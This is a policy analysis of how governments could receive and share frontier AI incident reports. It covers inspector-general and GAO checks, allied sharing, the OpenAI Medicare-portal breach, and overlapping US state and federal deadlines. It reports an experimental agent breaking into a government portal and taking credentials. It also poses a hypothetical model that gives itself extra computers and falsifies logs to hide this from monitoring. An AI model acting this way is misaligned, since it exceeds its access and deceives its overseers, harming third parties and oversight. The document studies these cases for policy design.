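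Congress can keep a warning from being suppressed or altered even when it can't protect the official who sends it. Representative Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would require the Commerce Department to tell congressional leaders of both parties about the most serious incidents within 48 hours. But the Secretary of Commerce would send the notice, so the official responsible for promoting growth would also decide how to describe the danger. A better rule would send the technical staff's own assessment to Congress and the Secretary at the same time. The Secretary could attach a disagreement but not change the text.

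A federal law sets a partial precedent by barring the executive branch from requiring the Securities and Exchange Commission and several banking regulators to clear their testimony before they send it to Congress. Presidents have long argued that such laws interfere with their control of the executive branch, so a dispute over an AI recipient could end up in court. Even then, the committees would know from a missed deadline that something was wrong, which they did not know when CAISI's reports stopped in June.

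Inspectors general investigate waste, abuse and misconduct inside federal departments. If one reports a particularly serious problem to the head of the department, the head must send the report to Congress within seven days. An inspector general could find out who ordered a finding removed or opened a company's filing without permission, but usually only after the event. She would also need technical help to judge whether the original finding was sound. The Executive Office of the President, which includes most White House staff, has no inspector general, so developers' reports would lose this check if the task force kept them.

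Inspectors general are also vulnerable to dismissal by the president. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 of them, including those for the Pentagon and the Energy Department. The law required him to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons, and he gave neither. A federal judge ruled in September 2025 that the dismissals were unlawful but declined to reinstate those who had sued.

The GAO may be a better check, because it works for Congress. Only Congress can remove the GAO's head, who serves a 15-year term. The Supreme Court held in 1986 that an official whom Congress can remove may not carry out the laws, so the GAO couldn't fine a developer or order it to stop an experiment. But it could examine a sample of the recipient's files each year and tell Congress whether the conclusions matched the evidence. Congress would need to give the GAO some staff who understand AI research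 and an explicit right to see developers' filings.

None of these checks would work without records. The statute should require anyone outside the recipient to put in writing any request for a filing or for a change to a finding, and should require the recipient to keep both the request and the original text. A phone call making such a request about the developer with the falling review rate would then itself break the law, and an honest official would have evidence to show the auditors.

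## Passing reports to other agencies and allied governments

Officials outside the receiving agency will sometimes have a good reason to ask for a company's report. CAISI can't repair a hospital's network or trace a foreign hacker, so a warning would often be useless if CAISI didn't share it. But the choice of first recipient matters less once reports are shared. Suppose Congress chose CAISI because developers trust its engineers, and CAISI then copied every filing to BIS, the NSA and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Each company's lawyers would write with the agency they trusted least in mind, and a thief would look for the least protected copy.

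Developers have good reason to fear this. As Hoefer points out, a candid record of what engineers knew, and when, could be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident.

### Sharing within one government

The 2022 law on infrastructure incidents makes CISA a clearinghouse for reports of cyberattacks and requires it to make each report available to other appropriate agencies within 24 hours. A clearinghouse forwards reports by subject, but one incident may involve several. If an AI agent escapes by exploiting a software flaw, CISA needs to know about the flaw and CAISI needs to know about the agent. With so little time to divide the report, a clearinghouse may send all of it to both agencies.

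Agencies can avoid this with a standing agreement on which parts of a report they will pass to each other. For example, CAISI might promise to send the NSA the internet addresses involved in a theft of model weights within an hour, but never the fraction of a company's research done by AI agents. The agreement would also state how the NSA may use the addresses, whether it may pass them on, and when it must delete them. If the agencies published the agreement, developers could check it before filing a report.

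A joint team lets officials from several agencies read a report together, so no agency needs its own copy. CAISI's predecessor set up a team called TRAINS in November 2024 to test models for national-security risks, with members from the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, among others. It is unconfirmed whether the team still meets. Members of a joint team also answer to superiors in their own agencies, who may ask them what they have read.

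In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) propose that the content of information should determine who receives it. Only government bodies would see the details of training runs, including the computing power and techniques used. Information on safety incidents, dangerous capabilities and safeguards would also go to independent experts and to other developers that had submitted reports. Under this scheme, the share of computing power that agents use would probably be disclosed only to government, while an account of how an agent switched off a monitor could also go to the experts and developers. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that the categories overlap, since a technique for making a model behave as intended is both a safeguard and part of how the company builds models. The overlap would be even greater in reports on automated research,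 because an explanation of how an agent escaped may also reveal how the company organises its experiments.

The Super Intelligence Force, which is designing the federal process for incident reports, has not announced which agencies would see a report or what they could use it for.

### Limits on using a report for enforcement

Companies would worry less about sharing if no agency could use a report to punish them. Aviation has had such a system since 1976. NASA collects confidential reports of mistakes and near-misses from pilots and others, many of whom would not have confided in the FAA, which can suspend their licences. NASA removes identifying details before it publishes anything. The FAA may not use the reports or information derived from them in enforcement, unless they concern accidents or crimes.

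NASA can keep a pilot's report anonymous because there are hundreds of thousands of pilots. With only five or six AI developers reporting, nobody could conceal for long which one had filed a report, so the developers would depend on legal limits on how agencies use the information. The 2022 cyber law generally forbids agencies from using information obtained solely through a company's report to regulate or penalise that company. Because of the word "solely", an agency could still act on the same facts if it can get them elsewhere.

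The FTC could use that opening. It has been investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies since the summer of 2026, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that the agency has since demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic on security incidents and safeguards. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also helps lead the Super Intelligence Force. He might read a confidential report there that a company's monitor had failed for three weeks, and within days the FTC could demand the monitor's logs. A bar that covered only the report would not stop this, because the logs are a separate source.

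A bar like the one in aviation would cover the logs too, if the report had led the FTC to them. But because of Ferguson's two roles, the FTC's lawyers would then have to show that he hadn't passed on what he read in the reports. The investigation began before the task force existed, so they could easily show this for an incident the FTC was already investigating, but not for a new one. No public evidence shows that the task force has passed any report to the FTC. Still, MeriTalk quotes Clayton as wanting a "candid and comprehensive" dialogue with companies, and a company that has just received a subpoena is unlikely to offer one. Ferguson could reduce the problem by staying out of either the reports or the investigation.

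A bar can also protect companies too much. A company that had misled its customers for a year might report the deception the day before the FTC found out, then claim that all the later evidence came from its report. Congress could prevent this by protecting only prompt, truthful reports and leaving investigators free to use what they learn from customers, employees or other companies.

### Agreements between allied governments

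An American bar on enforcement doesn't bind a foreign regulator, so sharing abroad needs its own rules. One of the most important is originator control, under which whoever supplied information must agree before anyone passes it on. If British intelligence sent the NSA a note under this rule, the NSA could not show it to Canada without Britain's consent. American agencies can put the same restriction on their own classified documents. A company's unclassified filing doesn't qualify automatically, but Congress could give developers a similar right of consent. That right should not cover warnings to victims, because a developer whose AI agent had broken into an ally's computers could then stop the ally from being told.

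Foreign courts can weaken originator control. In 2010 the English Court of Appeal published a summary of American intelligence about Binyam Mohamed, a former Guantánamo detainee, over the British government's objections. The substance had already been disclosed in an American court, and Parliament later made such disclosures harder. But if a developer's report were passed to the British government, its secrecy would still depend partly on British judges.

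General security agreements set the terms on which governments exchange classified information. The United States has them with Britain, Australia and many other allies. Each side promises to protect the other's material much as it protects its own, to use it only for the agreed purpose, and not to pass it to a third country without permission. Such an agreement could cover an NSA analysis of a foreign attack on a developer, but it would not cover the developer's own unclassified account.

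The Five Eyes partnership joins the intelligence agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The five countries' cyber agencies often publish joint warnings about foreign hackers, so an urgent AI warning could pass between people who already work together. But membership doesn't by itself authorise the NSA to share an American company's trade secrets with the other members. Under the Trade Secrets Act, the NSA would need authority from a statute or the company's consent.

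Antitrust law shows how cautious Congress has been about giving that authority. A 1994 law lets the FTC and the Justice Department share confidential evidence with a foreign competition authority under a formal agreement. Their only publicly known agreement is with Australia, signed in 1999. The law excludes the filings that companies must submit before large mergers, so officials who want to discuss these filings with foreign counterparts usually ask the companies for a waiver. A compulsory quarterly report on AI research would resemble a merger filing more than evidence of a cartel, and developers would no doubt ask for the same exclusion.

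CAISI and UK AISI have a memorandum of understanding to share research and model testing, according to Transformer. In their published joint tests, developers had given both institutes access. A memorandum can't override American law on trade secrets, and a developer may want to tell one institute more than the other. When Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI in September 2026, it still gave American organisations access. If CAISI was one of them, sending its results to UK AISI would have partly undone Anthropic's decision.

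The institutes also belong to an international network, which began in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its name or membership may have changed since. The members compare methods and run joint tests, and can do both without sharing a company's secrets.

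The EU AI Act requires officials to protect trade secrets and source code, request only the data they strictly need, and delete it when they no longer need it. Serious-incident reports go to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities, so several European governments may see them. The Commission may exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU if it has an arrangement with them that guarantees adequate confidentiality. CAISI and UK AISI might not qualify, since neither is a regulator.

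| Route | Could a developer's confidential report lawfully pass? | Has one passed? |
|---|---|---|
| Five Eyes | With the developer's consent or authority from a statute | None publicly known |
| General security agreements | Only if a government had lawfully classified it | None publicly known |
| CAISI and UK AISI memorandum | With the developer's consent or authority from a statute | Joint testing, but no known report on internal research |
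| Institutes' network | Each member's own law would decide | Joint testing, but no known report on internal research |
| EU AI Act | Yes, between the Commission and national authorities; outside the EU, under a confidentiality arrangement | Unconfirmed |

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 OpenAI asked an experimental model to research government spending on medicines for skin conditions. The model was for internal use only and lacked the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products. It failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency, then broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public portal run by another agency, Services Australia. There it ran commands, retrieved internal files and credentials, and wrote files, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). OpenAI has found no evidence that the model reached anyone's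 medical records.

On 23 November a minister released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses them to reconstruct most of the events described below.

| Date in Australia | What happened and who knew |
|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in the United States) | The agent enters the portal; nobody notices |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team finds the breach while reviewing billions of earlier agent runs |
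| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox meant for tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September | Services Australia's cybersecurity staff read the email, almost 36 hours later |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the flaw, tell the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) and take the portal offline |
| 17 September | The responsible minister's advisers receive a briefing |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office, the national cyber coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach |
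| 24 September | The prime minister tells the public |

It is unconfirmed whether any American agency knew about the incident before the Australian government did. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), citing the Guardian, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had met Australia's acting prime minister, Richard Marles, earlier in September. But according to the released documents, the government's response began with the email.

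On 16 September, OpenAI released six reports on misbehaving models through its own system for publishing incidents, but it left out the Australian case. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* explains that the company puts incidents affecting third parties on a "Slow Track".

A sharing duty would have shortened part of the delay. If American law had given OpenAI 72 hours from 12 August to tell CISA, and CISA another 24 hours to tell the affected country's cyber agency, ASD would have known by 16 August, 30 days earlier than it did. The main benefit would have been to close the flaw before anyone else used it, because the portal stayed online until 15 September. But about 55 of the 84 days between the breach and the email had passed before OpenAI recorded the incident, and only better monitoring could have shortened that period.

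Australia also needed its own sharing rule. Services Australia told ASD four days after its staff read the email, and on 19 September the minister's office had to ask whether anyone had involved the AI Safety Institute. The agency's security chief replied that staff had concentrated on verifying and fixing the flaw. That was a sensible priority, but it meant the officials who best understood AI heard about the incident late. KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) reports that the government was not confident it knew what the agent had done until OpenAI gave a technical briefing on 22 September. An early warning from Washington would have been more useful if it had come with an expert's explanation.

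Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian inquiry that the company had waited to report an incident because it wanted to understand more of the facts. He said it had learned to report with partial information and to use the right channels, so that several parts of a government hear about an incident. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the inquiry that they would welcome mandatory incident reporting, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). The Australian government is considering such a requirement.

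Early reports need corrections. OpenAI's email of 10 September said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. By the end of the month, the company said the model had retrieved some, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust*. An American recipient that had forwarded the first version to ten agencies would have had to make sure all ten received the correction.

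### How widely to share

The best argument for sharing reports widely is that the harm may occur far from the company. By early October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. A foreign agency can also see things that the first recipient can't, such as traces of the same agent on a local network. And if governments compare reports, a developer can't easily give each of them a different account.

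But the risk of a leak grows with each body that holds a report. If each had an independent 2% chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be 2% with one holder and about 18% with ten. These figures are invented, and real risks would vary, but the total rises quickly even when each body is fairly careful.

Allies also have their own AI companies, such as Mistral in France, which competes with OpenAI, and Cohere in Canada. An official who wants those companies to succeed would learn a lot from a report on how an American rival automates its research, and might pass it on. American developers may find this harder to accept than a leak inside Washington, because they would have little influence over the official's government and might never discover what she had shared.

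Some developers work in several countries. Google DeepMind, for example, has its headquarters in London and an American parent company. If its researchers in London found that an agent had evaded their controls, British officials could reasonably expect to hear about it directly rather than through CAISI. Google would then have to keep its reports to the two governments consistent, and either government might publish first. During the Medicare case, Services Australia's security chief planned to seek a promise that OpenAI would publish nothing without "mutual agreement". A similar promise between two governments could delay a public warning until the timing suited both.

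For most incidents, a recipient can avoid these problems by sending much less than the full report. The Australian government needed to know which server the agent had entered, when, and through which flaw, but not how OpenAI trains its agents. Periodic reports on automation contain few facts that another government would need in this way, so there is much less reason to send them abroad. An ally that wanted to follow the trend could receive the aggregate findings or require its own filings from developers that do research on its territory.

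### The US–China incident channel

The United States has also agreed to exchange warnings with China, a rival to which it would not send a developer's report. After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping on 25 September 2026, the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the channel would let either government promptly warn the other of a serious incident. He also expected the two governments to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release.

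The US and Chinese governments have not published a threshold for sending a warning. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, thinks one likely trigger is an agent that gains unauthorised access to websites in either country. In the same article, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If the Medicare portal had been Chinese, Triolo's trigger would have required a warning, but Chan's probably would not have.

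A warning could leave out the model's name and everything about how the company trained it. Even so, describing the flaw might harm the United States, because its intelligence agencies keep some software flaws secret for their own use. Officials would have to decide whether to disclose one of these flaws to prevent a misunderstanding.

VOA also reports Triolo's view that each government would first need a domestic system requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents, which the United States still lacks at the federal level. If an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, the US government might not learn of it until the company chose to report it or China complained.

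## Federal and state filing of the same report

No federal law yet requires AI developers to report serious incidents to the federal government, but from January 2027 at least two states will require reports of some incidents. A federal law could add another filing or replace the state ones. Saxena reported in September 2026 that pre-emption, in which federal law displaces state law, drew more opposition than any other part of the draft Great American AI Act.

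### A deception discovered on 4 January 2027

Suppose that at 10 a.m. on Monday 4 January 2027 a large developer establishes that a model it uses only internally has deceived its staff. While running training experiments, the model gave itself access to extra computers and wrote false entries in its activity log to hide this from the monitoring software. Nobody was hurt, and the company wasn't testing the model for deception. The company's lawyers must now work out whom to tell and by when.

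| Source of the duty | Deadline | Recipient | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act | Thursday 7 January, 10 a.m. (72 hours) | Office in the Department of Financial Services | In force from 1 January |
| FRONTIER Act | Thursday 7 January, 10 a.m. (72 hours) | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | Bill |
| Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act | Monday 11 January (seven days) | Secretary of Commerce | Bill |
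| California's SB 53 | Tuesday 19 January (15 days) | Cal OES | In force |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Signed; start of the reporting duty unconfirmed |
| EU AI Act | None for deception alone | AI Office | In force |
| Joint practices of October 2026 | None | CAISI and the NSA | Voluntary |

The dates for the two bills assume that Congress had passed them and that their rules were already in place, which in practice would take months. Even if the president had signed Moran's bill on 1 December 2026, the rules on which developers it covers would not have been due until 30 May 2027 under the 180-day limit in the U.S. House text.

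The laws differ on whether the event must be reported. California covers deception only if it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. New York amended its law in 2026 to follow much of California's wording, and appears to use the same test. Moran's bill covers any behaviour suggesting that a model is trying to deceive its operators or evade their oversight, regardless of the risk of catastrophe. The company's lawyers could reasonably decide that a few extra computers don't raise the risk of a disaster with more than 50 casualties. The company would then have to report the event to Commerce under Moran's bill, but not to either state.

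The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) copies California's test for deception but also makes any "loss of control" reportable, without defining the term. California counts a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. Three of the bill's four triggers don't require any harm, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill.

The European definition of a serious incident concerns harm to people, property, the environment, infrastructure or fundamental rights, so it wouldn't cover this deception. If the model had also copied its own weights out of the company, a signatory of the EU's code of practice would have five days, until Saturday 9 January, to tell the AI Office. The developer might still argue that the Act doesn't cover a purely internal model.

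The deadlines also start at different times. Suppose instead that engineers see a strange log entry on Monday 4 January, have good reason to believe by Wednesday 6 January that the model deceived them, and confirm it on Monday 11 January. The FRONTIER Act's 72 hours start with a reasonable belief, so that report is due on Saturday 9 January. New York's 72 hours start when the company determines that an incident has occurred, so its report is due on Thursday 14 January. California's 15 days start at discovery, which could mean either 6 or 11 January.

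Most of the content would be the same for every recipient. California requires the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use. The FRONTIER Act requires much the same. Moran's bill also requires the company to report which safeguard failed, whether it suspects an attacker, and how the event could affect national security. One engineer could write an account that covered all of this, so the main duplicated work would be legal. Lawyers would have to decide under each law whether the event counts, when the deadline started, and whether a later discovery requires a correction.

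Few events would currently meet the state definitions, so the burden is small, but it could grow quickly if legislators broadened those definitions. OpenAI has admitted to about 80 losses of control. A developer that had to report that many to four recipients would have to make 320 filings, not counting corrections.

### The argument over one recipient

When President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025, he argued for a single federal body, saying that companies seeking approvals "have to come to one source" (Hendrix, 2025, *Trump Signs Executive Order To Combat State AI Regulation*). But the reporting duties in California and New York don't require companies to get approval.

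The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte says that the FRONTIER Act's uniform standard would prevent a "patchwork of state regulations". According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the technology trade group CCIA estimated that displacing state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, including about $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. The estimate relies on CCIA's own assumptions. CCIA also counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025. Neither figure is much help in assessing duplicate incident reports, because only three states have passed relevant laws.

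*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a more useful argument, which Matt Schruers, who runs CCIA, made at a debate on 1 December. He said that "preemption for its own sake is not really an objective" and that companies need a consistent approach across the country. He worries that states will define AI products differently, as they have already done with incidents.

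Developers also have a legal reason to want one recipient. Moran's bill would limit how governments may use a report against the company that filed it. But the bill leaves state filing duties in place, and it doesn't protect a company from liability that others can establish with independently obtained information. If the developer in the example also reported the deception to Cal OES, California would have its own copy of the facts and could argue that the federal limits didn't cover that copy. A second filing could therefore remove much of the protection meant to encourage the company to be candid in the first.

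Supporters of state laws respond that Congress has left the states to regulate AI. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called state lawmakers "a backstop for tech accountability" and said that restricting them would be "a generational mistake", according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. The trade union federation AFL-CIO also opposed the June draft's pre-emption clause.

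The dispute doesn't follow party lines. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, wrote a bill that would have made large developers report safety incidents to a state AI office within 15 days. In February 2026 the White House told the state Senate's majority leader that the bill was "unfixable", and it died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia plans to reintroduce the bill, which could give developers another body to report to. But he said in the December debate that the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines. Most of the incidents in question involve such risks, so he might accept a federal recipient if the federal duty were strong enough.

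### The executive order of December 2025

Trump tried to limit state AI laws without waiting for Congress by signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order required the Attorney General to create an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge those laws in court, for example on the ground that they unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. It also required the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws, with particular attention to any that force developers to disclose or report information in violation of the First Amendment. Hendrix notes that Trump also wanted to tie some federal broadband money to each state's regulatory climate.

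The First Amendment argument seems stronger against a law that makes a company publish a statement than against one that requires a confidential incident report, since many industries already have to file reports with regulators. An executive order also can't cancel a state law by itself, so California's and New York's deadlines apply on 4 January unless a court blocks them or Congress overrides them. It is unconfirmed whether the litigation task force has sued over any of the three states' reporting laws. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) said in June that the administration's pre-emption effort had stalled in the courts.

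The order also directed the chair of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to start a proceeding on whether to adopt a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would displace conflicting state laws. The proceeding's current status is unconfirmed. The FCC can override state law only within the powers Congress has given it, which cover communications such as telephone, radio and cable services. A court may well doubt that those powers extend to a model that a company uses for its own research. If the FCC adopted a standard and required developers to file with it, it would become another candidate to receive the reports, though it has little experience testing AI.

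### Pre-emption in the 2026 bills

Congress, unlike the order, can pre-empt state AI laws, but it has been reluctant to do so. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, and an attempt to put pre-emption in the annual defence bill also failed. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

The Great American AI Act, a June 2026 discussion draft, would have frozen state laws on how companies build AI models for three years. It would still have required developers to report critical incidents to both federal and state regulators within 15 days, or within 24 hours for imminent dangers, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A letter from 203 state lawmakers opposed the freeze. Republican congressman Chip Roy called federal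 pre-emption a "non-starter", according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

The FRONTIER Act took over the draft's safety rules in July, but its pre-emption clause, as the sponsors describe it, has no three-year limit. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the clause would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, independent auditing and incident reporting. States would keep their general laws, their rules on how people use AI, and their protections for children. The summary says the clause targets the laws of California, New York and Illinois, but those laws already exist, so a state could argue in court that their obligations aren't "new". Congress could prevent that dispute by naming the laws it means to displace.

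Under the bill's text, incident reports would go to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, whom the Secretary would appoint. Large developers would also send that official a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another agreed schedule. Transformer's account in July described these assessments as published, but under the U.S. House text developers would submit them in confidence.

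The under secretary would have 180 days to open the reporting channel. If pre-emption took effect as soon as the president signed the bill, developers might not be required to report to anyone for up to six months. Congress could avoid this gap by keeping the state duties in force until the federal channel opened.

On 19 November, after the Democrats won both chambers, Trahan released a new summary that changes the clause to "floor preemption", which would let more protective state laws stand. Lau and colleagues report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him. She has not released the full text. The original bill lapses in January. As of September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no action on it since its referral to two House committees on 23 July.

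Anthropic's leaked draft would also displace much state law, so the blogger thezvi considered it not clearly better than passing nothing. Andy Jung of the think tank TechFreedom said of pre-emption that "the longer you wait, the harder it gets", because states keep passing different laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress’s Hands* (2026).

### Four ways to reduce duplicate filing

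Full pre-emption removes the most duplication. In the example, the developer would send one report to Commerce, and its lawyers would apply one definition. Pre-emption also removes every state duty that the federal law does not match, so any mistake in the federal definition would apply nationwide.

Under compliance equivalence, a filing under one law satisfies a similar duty under another. The August blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation would let federal compliance satisfy a state requirement only if the federal duty covers the same conduct and is at least as protective. Other state laws would stay in force, and states could go beyond the federal minimum. Moran's seven-day report would be too slow to replace New York's 72-hour one. It might replace California's report on the deception, because it would arrive sooner and under a broader definition. But California could argue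 that a report it may not use for enforcement is less protective, even if it arrives sooner. The blueprint doesn't specify who would decide such disputes, so the statute would have to name an official or leave them to the courts.

California can already choose to accept a federal filing. SB 53 lets Cal OES designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer using this route must tell Cal OES, and breaking the federal standard then counts as breaking California law. The October practices include guidance on incidents but set no deadline, so they would be a poor match for California's 15-day deadline. No federal incident-reporting law qualifies for designation yet.

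The federal law doesn't have to require that California receive a copy of the report, so Cal OES might never see it, and the attorney general might not learn that a developer had failed to file one. The power to accept a federal report in place of a state one also covers only incident reports. A developer would still owe California its regular summaries on internal use, even if it sent nearly identical ones to the federal government.

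A single shared form would leave every law in place. The developer would describe the event once, answer a few extra questions for particular recipients, and send the form through a common portal. Any correction would reach all recipients at the same time. The portal would have to meet the shortest deadline in any of the laws, and it would need strong protection.

| Remedy | Filings for the example, if a federal 72-hour duty applied | What a state would receive | Main weakness |
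|---|---|---|---|
| Full pre-emption | One | Nothing, unless Congress required copies | Depends on one recipient and one definition |
| Compliance equivalence | One where the federal duty is at least as protective | Reports on matters the federal duty doesn't cover | Someone must judge equivalence |
| California's designation power | One fewer than before | Possibly nothing on incidents, though it could still enforce | Each state must decide for itself |
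| Single shared form | One form, sent to each recipient | The same report as the federal body | Definitions and penalties still differ |

Compliance equivalence and a shared form work well together. The form would show which laws an event triggered, and equivalence would remove the need for a separate state filing where the federal one was good enough. For incident reports, Congress could also make equivalence conditional on the state receiving a copy, so that the developer would file once and the state would still get the information.

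### Duplicate reporting of cyber incidents

Companies that suffer cyberattacks have faced this problem for years. In September 2023 the Department of Homeland Security told Congress that 22 federal agencies administered 45 requirements to report cyber incidents, and that agencies had proposed seven more. The department recommended common definitions, deadlines and forms, and asked agencies to consider a single portal. Any one company faces fewer than 45 federal requirements, because many of them cover a single industry. But the count leaves out state laws, and every state has its own on breaches of personal data.

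Harmonisation has been slow since then. In December 2023 a Securities and Exchange Commission rule took effect that requires public companies to disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding it is material. In 2024 CISA proposed letting a company skip its filing under the new infrastructure law if it had already sent another federal agency substantially similar information within a similar time. This compliance equivalence inside the federal government would apply only where the two agencies had agreed to share reports. CISA then missed its October 2025 deadline for the final rule. A Senate bill to create a harmonisation committee did not become law in the Congress that ended in January 2025. Whether the number of requirements has fallen since 2023 is unconfirmed.

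This history is good evidence that agencies rarely merge reporting duties once each has its own rules, forms and staff. It supports agreeing on common AI definitions now, while only three states have relevant laws. It is weaker evidence that duplication would overwhelm AI developers, because hospitals and small banks have to file cyber reports, while the AI laws with the heaviest duties cover a few companies with large legal departments.

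The comparison also suggests starting with the form, because it requires the least agreement. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a single entry point for incident reports under several EU laws on cybersecurity and data. The reports would still go to the authorities responsible under each law. The proposal's current status is unconfirmed.

### The case for a second recipient

Some duplication is useful because the first recipient may do nothing. Suppose a federal office fails to act on one serious warning in five, and a less expert state office fails on one in two. If their failures were independent, both would fail on only one warning in ten. A second state office with the same failure rate as the first would reduce this to one in twenty. The first extra recipient therefore helps more than the second, while each one adds to the risk of a leak.

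In practice, the offices' failures wouldn't be independent. If the developer's report hid the important fact, every office that relied on it could make the same mistake. Each office might also assume that another was dealing with the matter. But some causes of silence affect only one recipient. A Commerce Secretary could tell an under secretary to leave a report alone, but he couldn't silence an official in New York, and he would know that the official might ask what he had done.

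A disclosure law in a single state can bring an incident to light elsewhere, as California's data-breach law did in 2005. The data broker ChoicePoint had sold personal records to criminals, and at first it notified only about 35,000 Californians. California was then the only state that required such notices. After attorneys general in other states objected, the company notified about 110,000 more people around the country. Without California's law, people in other states would have heard about the incident much later, if at all. The parallel is imperfect because the notices went to the victims and not to a government office.

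Requiring a company to file the same report with a second government body does not help if the company tells nobody. Starting in 2016, Uber hid a large data breach for about a year, although many states required it to notify the victims. Whistleblowers and inspections protect against concealment better than a second filing does.

The FRONTIER Act would give states a backup role without requiring developers to file a second report. State attorneys general could opt in to receive incident reports and the regular summaries on internal use. They could also sue a developer that broke the reporting rules, though their cases would pause if the federal government sued over the same violation. A bill with these provisions could displace state reporting laws and still let states act on a report that Commerce ignored.

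The bill treats copies of incident reports and routine research reports the same way, which is a mistake. A state that receives an incident report may be able to warn victims or ask why Commerce has not acted. It has much less use for detailed accounts of how a company automates its research. The bill's reporting section also has no public-records exemption for either kind of report, so public access to a state's copy could depend on that state's law. For routine reports, an attorney general could receive only a notice of filing, with the right to ask for more if something went wrong.

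Copies would be even more useful if Commerce had to tell the attorneys general within a fixed time whether it had opened an inquiry, asked the developer for changes or decided to do nothing. In the example, if New York received the report on 7 January and had heard nothing by the end of the month, it could ask the developer its own questions.
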